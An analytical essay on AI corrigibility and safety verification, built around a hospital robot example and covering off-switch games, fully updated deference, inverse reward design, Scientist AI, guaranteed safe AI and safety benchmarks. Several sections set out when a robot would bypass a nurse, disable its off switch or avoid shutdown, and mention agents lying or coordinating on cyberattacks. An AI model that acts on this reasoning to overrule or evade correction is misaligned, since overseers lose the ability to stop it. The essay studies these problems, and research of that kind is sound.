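
The robot asks the nurse before going in, although nobody gave it a rule about obeying nurses. It does so because she will stop it exactly when going in would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always judges correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm.

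If the robot were certain that going in was worth 10, asking a perfect nurse would gain it nothing, and asking a fallible one would make things worse. It would also gain nothing from a stop button that went off at random. So asking helps only if the robot is unsure and the nurse's decision depends on whether the action is good.

Real nurses make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability q, asking is worth

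8(1 − q) − 4q = 8 − 12q

Asking is worth more than 4 only when q is below one third. At q = 0.4, it is worth 3.2, so the robot goes in without asking.

The paper uses a more realistic pattern of mistakes, in which people err less often when more is at stake. The person allows an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 5, the nurse wrongly stops a good trip 12% of the time but allows a bad one only 2% of the time, and asking is worth about 7. With β = 20, those figures are 38% and 27%, and asking is worth just under 4, so the robot goes ahead. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both are usually unrealistic.

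A robot can reasonably ignore some people's attempts to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't have a big red off switch. A hospital robot might also discount a confused patient who keeps pressing the button. But the robot needs to know how often people make mistakes. If it thinks nurses err 40% of the time when they really err 5%, it takes an action worth 4 when asking would have been worth 7.4.

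Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot extremely unsure of everything. A robot that asked at every door would be very easy to correct, but porters would soon go back to carrying the medicine themselves. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

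### Learning the objective from people

The off-switch game is a tiny example of an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each thing the person might want, θ, and revises it after seeing the person do a:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the night nurse wanting deliveries brought into the ward and wanting them left outside. It estimates a 90% chance that she would hold the door open if she wanted them inside, and a 30% chance if she wanted them outside, since she might be holding it for someone else. If she holds the door, the probability that she wants the robot inside rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. The robot then picks the action with the best average result over both possibilities,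 including the value of anything it would learn. It may therefore ask a question or wait and watch without a separate rule for doing so.

For years, researchers solved these games only when there were around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a Minecraft player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. The assistant earns a point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each wrong change, but it has to infer which changes are correct from what the player does.

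The assistant has some similarity to LeCun's planner, because it searches through possible futures using a learned network. The network also predicts the player's next actions and the reward, however, so no designer has to write the goal into a formula. The results below are for houses that were not in the training data, with a simulated player:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the player placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
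|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, a standard trial-and-error method | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

The PPO assistant built almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero also reduced real players' work, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built some walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. A planner with a fixed objective that specified the wrong wall height would have put the block back.

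This is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal from someone's behaviour. But the scores measure how helpful the assistant was, so they are weak evidence of whether it would accept being stopped.

### Treating the coded cost as evidence

Designers who have already written a cost function don't have to throw it away. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designers wanted. They assume that a designer usually writes a function that leads to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. Written for costs, the assumption is

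P(coded cost | true cost) ∝ exp(−β × average true cost of the behaviour it produces in testing)

where β now measures how good the designer is at writing costs. The robot works backwards from this to a probability for each possible true cost.

Suppose the designers tested the robot only in corridors without fire doors. A penalty for blocking fire doors would not have changed the robot's behaviour in those tests, so its absence from the cost they wrote is no evidence that doors don't matter. If the designers had watched the robot park across fire doors during testing and left the cost alone, the robot could reasonably conclude that they didn't mind.

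Being unsure about the cost doesn't make a planner careful by itself. Say the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that blocking the door carries a penalty of 30:

| Plan | Cost without a penalty | Average cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the fire door | 14 | 17 | 44 |
| Stop further on | 18 | 18 | 18 |

A planner that minimises the average still blocks the door, exactly as a planner would if its fixed cost included a penalty of 3. Uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only if the robot can learn more before acting or plans for bad cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agent plan for the worst of a sample of plausible costs.

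"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a grid with grass, dirt and a target. The designer's map had no lava, but 5% of the squares in the test map did. An agent that took the coded reward literally often walked into the lava. The agent using inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even with no lava detector and only 50 raw numbers describing each square. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labeled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target. A guardrail built on a frozen classifier, as in LeCun's design, could fail the same way.

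The method also makes an agent avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. The set of possible true rewards has to include something close to the real one, and the method's simple assumption about designers ignores systematic mistakes. If the test corridor had a fire door and the designers overlooked the robot in front of it, the robot would take their oversight as evidence that it was allowed to be there.

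### Fully updated deference

As the robot learns what the staff want, it has less reason to ask them. In the example of the closed ward, the highest error rate at which it would still ask depends on how sure it is that it should go in:

| Probability that going in is right | Gain from asking a perfect nurse | Highest error rate at which it still asks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 1 | 9.5% |
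| 99% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.2% |

At 99.9% confidence, the robot would overrule a nurse who was wrong only once in 400 decisions. Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned everything it can from people behaves like one with a fixed objective, so whether it accepts correction depends on what it has learned.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so asking people more questions would improve its choice of colour but would not benefit them.

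The robot may also stop deferring before it has learned everything. Suppose it could check the examination schedule to find out what is happening in the ward, and that checking reduced its payoff by 1, from 8 to 7. Asking a nurse who errs 20% of the time is worth 5.6, so the robot would bypass her, read the schedule and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the off-switch game. A robot with other sources of information may have a reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

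Defenders of assistance games can reasonably reply that if the robot really has learned what the staff want, a nurse who stops it by mistake makes things worse by the staff's own standards, so the robot is right to carry on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the desired response to a shutdown request depend on the circumstances for a similar reason. There is also no particular reason why a machine that gave the truth some probability at the start, and interprets people's behaviour correctly, would become certain of something false. If the machine has a lot at stake, spending a very long time learning first could be worthwhile.

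But people want an off switch mainly for when the machine has learned the wrong thing. The reply is right that the fault then lies in the machine's starting beliefs or its interpretation of people, but that doesn't help the nurse facing a robot that is wrong and 99.9% sure it is right.

### A single sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through a case of this kind. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. In 10% of robots, a programmer's sign error in the reward function makes the robot score the −50 outcome as +54.

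When the risky action is a disaster, a faulty robot takes it whatever the person recommends. This happens in 5% of all cases and causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robots can gain in the other cases. A shutdown button changes nothing, because the faulty robot is certain about the sign and has no reason to obey. It is still unsure what the person wants and still learns from the person's instructions, but it draws the wrong conclusion from them.

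If programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can tell it to take the safe action and then shut down. The average result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This stops working if the robot can avoid the place where the button applies, because a faulty robot will do so. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even the sound robots shut themselves down and do no work. If it equals what the robot would otherwise have received, the button works when avoiding it slightly lowers the robot's total reward and fails when avoiding it slightly raises that total.

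Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small, verified module, rather than on the whole reward function and all the starting beliefs being right. This favours LeCun more than Russell, because a locked, hard-coded stop command is such a module, though the designers still have to prevent the planner from driving round the nurse.

### When the robot and the nurse know different things

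The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption, the robot sometimes has a reason to bypass even a person who reasons perfectly.

In their example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The code works on only one version of the operating system, old or new, and only the assistant knows which. Only the user knows which version is installed. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

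| Installed version | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old version should refuse, because running the code would average −1, and a user with the new version should agree. The average over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The user does nothing wrong in either version, but doesn't know which code the assistant has, while the assistant knows that old code can do little damage.

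The obvious remedies can make the machine defer less often. Garber and colleagues prove this for giving the person more information, giving the machine less, and letting the two exchange short messages. If one of them can pass on everything it observes, the other can safely make all the decisions, but a nurse has no time to read everything the robot's sensors record. The proofs cover a single decision and assume that the person makes no mistakes and that asking them has no drawback, so they don't show how often these remedies would reduce deference in a hospital.

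*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines how assistance games can also give a machine a reason to tamper with what people observe. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an assistance-game agent always stops when a vigilant person would have told it to, but few hospitals could guarantee them all. The agent must be able to work out the person's private information, know everything else the person observes and control whether it shuts down. The person must never ask it to stop when continuing would be better.

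### What the robot has to know about people

If designers replace a fixed objective with an assistance game, they no longer have to write down what people want, but they do have to model how people's behavior depends on what they want. Part of the specification gap therefore becomes an error in that model.

Suppose the robot is wrong about why nurses hold doors. It believes that a nurse who doesn't want it inside holds the door 30% of the time, but nurses are polite and the real figure is 80%. After seeing the nurse hold the door on five nights, it compares the two possibilities:

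- By its own model, the odds that she wants it inside are (0.9/0.3)⁵, or 243 to 1.
- With the correct figure, they are (0.9/0.8)⁵, or 1.8 to 1.

The robot is 99.6% sure when it should be 64% sure, and each additional night makes it more confident. More data doesn't fix this kind of error, because the robot interprets all of it with the same wrong model.

Engineers would also find this error hard to detect. They can check a prediction of where the nurse will walk against a recording. But a nurse who holds the door out of politeness and one who wants the robot to come in can look identical on the recording, so a model can predict a nurse's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what she wants.

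Recent theory mostly assumes that this problem doesn't arise. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a machine learns from one action depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done with any other goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) assumes that people's choices contain random errors, but that the robot knows how large those errors tend to be. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) assumes that the assistant doesn't know the person's preferences but observes the true reward after every round. To give the hospital robot that information, somebody would have to score every delivery accurately, including the ones whose harm nobody noticed.

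Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of human players, and the best one combined a planning search with imitation of real players' recorded behaviour. A hospital could build a similar model from recordings of its porters and nurses, and it would probably learn more about small everyday preferences than any designer could write down. Preferences about rare and serious matters are harder to learn this way. Nobody may need the fire door in a month of recordings, so the robot couldn't tell it apart from a door that people don't care about.

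### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, proposes Scientist AI, a system that has no goals and only predicts. It could estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if that probability is above a threshold. The robot's planner would still have the goal of finishing its deliveries, but the predictor would have no goal that could lead it to understate the danger.

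In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents coordinated towards "goals nobody had specified", such as launching cyberattacks. LeCun blamed the Hugging Face attack on poor oversight and design, whereas Bengio writes that managing such risks involves more than cybersecurity.

A veto of this kind demands a lot from the predictions. One way to make it cautious is to have the predictor average over several theories of how the world works, each weighted by how well it explains the evidence. If the correct theory has weight w, then

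estimated probability of harm ≥ w × real probability of harm

because the other theories can add to the estimate but can't subtract from it. Dividing by w gives a limit on the real probability. Suppose the veto threshold is one in a million, and the robot again makes 57,600 decisions in a shift:

| Weight of the correct theory | Highest real risk that can pass, per decision | Highest risk over a shift |
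|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2 in a million | 11% |
| 0.1 | 10 in a million | 44% |
| 0.01 | 100 in a million | 99.7% |

These limits are weak, but they hold for every action, so a planner can't break them by searching thousands of plans for one that gets past the veto. An ordinary accuracy score gives no such protection. The limits disappear if the correct theory has no weight, as when none of the theories includes wet floors. They also assume that the predictor computes the average exactly. A neural network would only approximate it, and a thorough search could find the actions where the approximation is too low.

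The caution might also leave the robot standing still for much of its shift. If a theory with a weight of just one in 1,000 predicts a one in 500 chance of harm, it adds two in a million to the estimate, which is enough for a veto on its own.

Bengio's proposal doesn't remove the specification gap either, because the predictor needs a definition of harm. If harm is defined as the robot hitting someone, even a perfect predictor will classify parking at the fire door as safe.

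### LeCun's answer

In a February 2026 post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, LeCun rejected the idea of AI without goals. He answered that no system is useful without an objective, and that guardrails should keep it safe while it pursues one.

Taken literally, the first part is too strong. A weather forecasting program is useful even though it isn't designed to influence the weather. LeCun's world model is also a predictor, and he considers it the most important part of his design. He could reply that even a predictor has an objective, since it is trained to reduce prediction error, but Bengio is concerned with systems that try to change the world.

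LeCun is right that a predictor can't deliver medicine, so a hospital that adopted Bengio's proposal would still need a planner with a task cost. The veto would restrict that planner much as a hard constraint does in LeCun's design. Both men would have the robot reject plans that a learned model predicts will cause harm. They differ on whether that model should be part of the agent, and the evidence leans towards Bengio. If the planner and the veto use the same world model, the veto can't catch a hazard missing from that model. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, a separate safety encoder distinguished most of the scenes that the planner's latent state could not.

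## Gathering evidence that the model and the cost are good enough

Before the hospital robot starts work, somebody has to decide whether its safeguards, world model and cost are good enough. Testing can show how the real robot behaved under test conditions. A proof can cover every situation that a mathematical model allows, but it applies to the real robot only as far as that mathematical model is right.

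### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the robot has a probability p of hurting someone on any trip, and the trips are independent. The chance of n trips without an injury is then (1 − p)^n. Engineers can rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

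| Trips without an injury | Highest injury rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

One robot making 100 trips a day would need 82 years to make three million trips, and a hundred robots would need about ten months. If one injury occurred, the same claim would require about 4.7 million trips.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That leaves considerable uncertainty, because a vehicle that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of a clean record. For 95% confidence, it would have to drive three million miles without an intervention.

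They also warn that the conclusion may not last, since people might drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them. Similarly, nurses who learn that the robot always stops may start stepping out in front of it. The three million trips have to be made under the conditions in which the hospital will use the robot, and the robot's presence may change those conditions.

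Trips in the same building are not fully independent either. Suppose the robots made their three million trips in ten hospitals, and the hazard is a kind of glass door that the laser scanner can't detect. The test then provides a sample of only ten for estimating how many hospitals have such doors. Even if none of the ten had such a door, up to 26% of other hospitals could.

Observers also have to recognise the harm. If they notice only half the injuries, the bound doubles to 6/n. If nobody realises that blocking a fire door is harmful, three million trips without recorded harm are no evidence that the agent keeps fire doors clear. When engineers retrain the world model, they have to start counting again or find a reason to believe the new version is at least as safe.

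Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of trials by testing parts separately. If the laser scanner and the camera each miss at most one person in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person at most once in a million. Each sensor then needs only about 3,000 trials without a miss. But if a bed hides one person in 100,000 from both sensors, they will both miss at least ten people in a million. To rule out shared failures as rare as one in a million by testing alone, the engineers would need about three million trials of the two sensors together, so testing them separately would not reduce the number of trials.

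Simulated trips are much easier to run, but three million of them bound only the failure rate in the simulator. Wang and colleagues note that a physics-based simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its data and how well it generalises. A learned simulator of the hospital would therefore need much the same checks as the robot's own world model.

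### Proofs about a model

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio and Russell, argue that testing alone will not be enough for powerful AI systems. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. They propose a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components:

- A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about.
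- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Unlike most task costs, the specification must be one that a system can satisfy completely. A system that has satisfied it has no reason to optimize further.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

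| Component | Scale | Near the bottom | In the middle | Near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | Trained black-box simulator (1) | Causal models fully audited by experts (3) | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws (4) |
| Safety specification | 0–7 | Judges' intuitions (1) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), or logic that relies on learned classifiers (4) | Everything people want in every context (7) |
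| Verifier | 0–10 | Ad hoc tests (1) | Automated search for failures (4 and 5) | Sound bound on the probability of failure (9) |

LeCun's learned world model would be at Level 1. The half-metre rule would be at Level 3 if the robot calculated distances from its laser scanner, and at Level 4 if a classifier had to find people in the latent state. Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at Level 8 or above for strong guarantees. LeCun's planner checks the plans it considers against its own predictions, which isn't a guarantee about every situation the robot might meet.

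A proof could provide that wider coverage by bounding the predicted cost of everything the robot might do. Finding one may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check it, so the hospital wouldn't have to trust whoever found it. The other two terms of the sum for harm, model error and the specification gap, would still need other evidence.

Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about model error. They allow for it with the same horizon bound, so the more steps a proof covers, the less it guarantees.

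### Whether a proof can cover the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such proofs will establish much about physical systems any time soon. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

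Dickson adds that modelling the most serious threats would require rules for biology and human behaviour that nobody has, along with detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Nobody has proved that any drone or autonomous car will not crash, although such a proof would be very valuable. A proof also describes a particular machine, so a buyer would have to inspect the real one to check that it matches. Even changing the hospital robot's brake pads could mean that it no longer matches the proof.

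A co-author of the original paper answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it allows everything that can really happen. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, and it would give designers the one-sided bound the safety argument needs.

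It can work in the corridor, at a price. Suppose the model makes no prediction about where people will walk and assumes only that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. The designers can't prove that people will always be half a metre away, because anyone can walk up to a parked robot. They can try to prove that the robot never moves while someone is that close. Before it stops, the robot travels v²/2a and a person walking towards it covers 2v/a, where v is the robot's speed and a its braking. With half a metre added, it needs this much clear space:

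| Robot's speed (m/s) | Clear space on a dry floor, braking at 1 m/s² | Clear space on a wet floor, braking at 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 m | 2.8 m |
| 1.0 | 3.0 m | 5.5 m |
| 1.5 | 4.6 m | 8.8 m |

In an ordinary corridor, the robot would have to stop nearly every time someone walked past, and a running child would still violate the assumption. The designers could let it pass people more closely by assuming that they won't suddenly turn into its path, but the proof would then depend on predicting what individuals do. The co-author concedes that guaranteed safe AI is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, and not promising for chatbots. It is better suited to electrical grids and supply chains.

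Dickson and the co-author also disagree about viruses. Dickson thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years, but in 2022 researchers could simulate only a very simple cell for 20 minutes. The co-author proposes refusing to make a virus's sequence if a check finds that any protein it encodes could help the virus enter a human cell. This would block some useful gene therapies but is far easier than simulating a body. The check addresses infection well, but it doesn't cover another danger Dickson mentions, that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A machine could therefore meet the specification and still make something dangerous.

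The co-author also suggests monitoring the system in use. If observations depart from what the model allows, the system switches to a more cautious controller. The verifier then has to show only that the cautious controller could recover from wherever the main one might take the system in the next step or two. For the robot, this is similar to the braking shield. It helps only if the monitor detects the departure while there is still time to stop.

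Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good world models must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need good predictions. But the AI's model could be accurate without anyone being able to audit it. Their stronger argument is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing down a model at least makes those assumptions visible. A critic commenting under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would write down a sound overapproximation of human psychology. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research aims and describes them as still challenging to construct.

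### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

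ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the programme's machine learning, and ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* scheduled that work for 2026 and 2027. In late 2025, ARIA moved away from that plan and expanded the work on languages and tools for writing models and checking proofs. It then shifted the main focus of the applications towards cybersecurity. Nora Ammann has replaced David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, as programme director.

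The change moves the programme towards software, where Dickson and the co-author who answered him agree that verification already works. It doesn't show that proofs about physical systems are impossible, but a hospital hoping to buy a robot proven to behave safely among patients will probably have to wait.

### A case where checking works

Checking is straightforward when everyone accepts the model and the specification. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, built the benchmark DESPITE on this basis. It contains 12,279 robot tasks written in a formal planning language. Each task lists the objects, the possible actions, the conditions each action requires and its effects.

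A counter, d, starts at zero and rises whenever the robot takes an action that is dangerous in the current state. For example, putting a knife on the table raises d only if a child is near the table. A plan is feasible if every action in it is possible and it reaches the goal. A feasible plan is safe if d is still zero at the end. A program can check both conditions exactly, so the result doesn't depend on who is judging.

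Zhang and colleagues asked 23 language models to write plans. The models could see that a child was near the table, but not the rules about which actions were dangerous. These are some results on 1,044 of the harder tasks:

| Language model | Plans that reach the goal | Share of those plans that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6% | About 71% |
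| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | Over 90% | 48.2% |

Being good at planning didn't make these models safe. Among the 18 open-source models, the share of plans that were feasible ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share that avoided danger, feasible or not, stayed between 38% and 57%. Larger models produced more plans that were both feasible and safe, mainly because more of their plans were feasible.

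Zhang and colleagues tested the proprietary models in November 2025, so newer ones may do better. A panel of models had also found the 1,044 tasks difficult. On the other hand, the task descriptions contain almost nothing irrelevant. When the researchers added 2 to 64 unnecessary actions to some tasks, the rate of safe plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points.

DESPITE also contains a result in LeCun's favour. Zhang and colleagues accepted a task only if an ordinary planning program, which had the danger rules, could find a safe plan for it. So a planner with an exact model and a hard constraint can reach the goal safely in every task. This is partly because they discarded the tasks where no such plan could be found, and the comparison is unfair to language models that had to guess the rules. But the result shows what "safe by construction" would look like given a perfect model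 and a complete list of dangers.

Even here, "safe" means safe according to the rules. In the knife example, the safe plan is to put the knife in a drawer and close it, which the rules count as keeping it away from the child. But many small children can open a drawer, and if the rules don't mention that, the checker will correctly report that the plan triggers no danger.

### LeCun's comparison with aircraft

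In the 2025 discussion published by Digital Watch, LeCun said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up. He reasoned that engineers have spent decades making jet engines and aircraft reliable, and will do the same for AI. He also said that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem".

The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries, while AI is hardly regulated. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already has to pass careful tests and get official authorisation. That is a fair answer for those products, but it implies that their safety depends on outside evidence as well as on design.

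The history of bridge building partly supports him. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineering can make dangerous things very safe, but those early bridges were not safe by construction, and the people who used them were at risk.

Aviation has a system that resembles LeCun's planner. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent mid-air collisions, advises pilots to climb or descend. Its designers wrote a fixed cost, with a large penalty for a near collision and small penalties for needless alerts. A computer calculated in advance which advice had the lowest expected cost in each state of a probabilistic model and stored the results in a table.

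In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved which collision-avoidance advice is safe in which positions, given stated assumptions about how the pilot responds and how the other aircraft flies. They found cases where the advice from a development version of ACAS X conflicted with their theorem. Optimising a carefully designed cost function had not prevented these conflicts, and the comparison gave the designers specific cases to examine.

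Several things made this proof possible, and an open-ended planner of the kind LeCun hopes for would have few of them:

| What helped | ACAS X | Hospital robot | Open-ended planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Simple equations for climbing and descending | For its brakes, but not for people's movements | Only for the physical parts of its tasks |
| Few state variables | A handful, such as relative height and time to closest approach | A few for braking, perhaps hundreds in the latent state | As many as its learned model uses |
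| An agreed definition of harm | Aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | For collisions, but not for noise, delay or blocked doors | None that covers all its tasks |
| Records | Radar tracks and reports of near collisions | Some, from porters and their trolleys | Few for tasks that nobody has done before |

People are a weak point even in aviation, so a proof that assumes pilots follow a collision-avoidance system's advice doesn't cover every flight. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, even though the predecessor of ACAS X had advised them to climb.

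The comparison with aircraft is therefore reasonable for the robot's brakes, but much less convincing for a machine meant to handle any task, because aviation became safe by repeatedly flying similar machines in similar conditions and investigating the crashes. Airlines make more than 30 million flights a year, so they collect three million trials in about a month.

### Why the cost is harder to check than the model

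When the world model is wrong about something the robot can observe, the robot eventually sees something it didn't predict, such as a nurse stopping when it expected her to keep walking. A monitor can detect these mismatches, and engineers can measure how often they happen. A mistake in the cost may not cause a mismatch. If the cost doesn't penalize blocking the fire door, the robot can correctly predict that it will finish its trip in front of the door, and the monitor will detect no error.

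Engineers could instead show the ward staff pairs of outcomes, ask which is worse and compare the answers with the coded costs. The 3/n bound applies here too, so 300 pairs without a disagreement would show that staff disagree with the cost on at most about 1% of pairs chosen in the same way. But the planner doesn't choose outcomes that way, so the bound may not hold for the ones it chooses. The staff may also disagree with each other. If one nurse wants the robot to wait by the lifts and another wants that space kept clear, engineers can't determine by measurement which of them is right.

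Watching what people do is limited in a different way because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, most kinds of data can't uniquely identify a person's reward function, even in unlimited amounts. Suppose porters always let patients pass, and waiting never costs them more than 10 seconds. Their behaviour fits a penalty of either 11 seconds or 5,000 seconds for a close pass, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between the two. The difference would matter if the robot were carrying adrenaline and had to choose between a close pass and a one-minute wait.

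DESPITE gives some idea of how often a formally valid rule looks wrong to people. A language model wrote the danger rules, and 18,219 of the resulting tasks passed automatic checks. Human reviewers then rejected almost a third of these because the logic was questionable, the setting was implausible or the dangers were incomplete. They rejected 55% of the tasks derived from a database of social norms.

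The language models had the same difficulty with norms. Privacy violations and breaches of social norms made up 18% of the tasks that were easiest to do safely and 40% of those that were hardest. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is because sensors can detect a burn or a spill, but consent and good timing have to be inferred. Engineers testing a guardrail for empathy would face that problem both when building it and when judging whether it had worked.

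Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications disagree. For example, one might forbid stopping within two metres of a fire door, while another might allow it for ten seconds. Staff could look at a case where the two lead to different behaviour and choose the behaviour they prefer, which is much easier than writing the rule. But this method can't reveal a harm that both specifications leave out.

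### A safety argument for the hospital robot

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that the robot causes serious harm on at most one trip in 10,000. The robot has a braking shield, and the engineers have used the methods above. Their argument might have five premises:

1. The sensors detect everyone in the robot's way in time, and people move within the limits that the proof assumes. Observers followed 60,000 trips and saw no exception, so exceptions occur on at most one trip in 20,000.
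2. The brakes work as assumed. In 600 hard stops on a wet floor, none took longer than the assumed distance, so at most one in 200 would. The robot's records show that it brakes hard on a wet floor on no more than one trip in 100, which again gives one trip in 20,000.
3. When the first two premises hold, the robot does not drive into anyone. A formal proof of the shield establishes this.
4. The hospital, the robot and the way people behave around it remain as they were during the tests. A monitor looks for changes, and the engineers repeat the tests after any repair, refurbishment or update that could affect the first three premises.
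5. The robot does no serious harm in any other way. Nurses and a fire officer have reviewed its routes and its cost, and staff can report incidents.

The two failure rates add up to one trip in 10,000. Each rate holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. If a trip lasts five minutes, the observers would need 5,000 hours to gather this evidence, which is a lot of time but not an absurd amount.

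The first three premises don't involve LeCun's planner, because the shield works without the planner's world model or cost. The cost matters in the fifth premise, which has to cover the fire door, the late medicine, the noise at night and anything else the robot might do without touching anyone.

The fifth premise is the weakest because it is the only one that depends on people having thought of every serious harm, and because the reviewers' approval doesn't give a failure rate. The hospital could ask nurses to watch recordings of 3,000 trips and report anything that worries them. If they found nothing, the harms they can recognise would occur on at most one trip in 1,000. That limit is ten times the rate in the claim.
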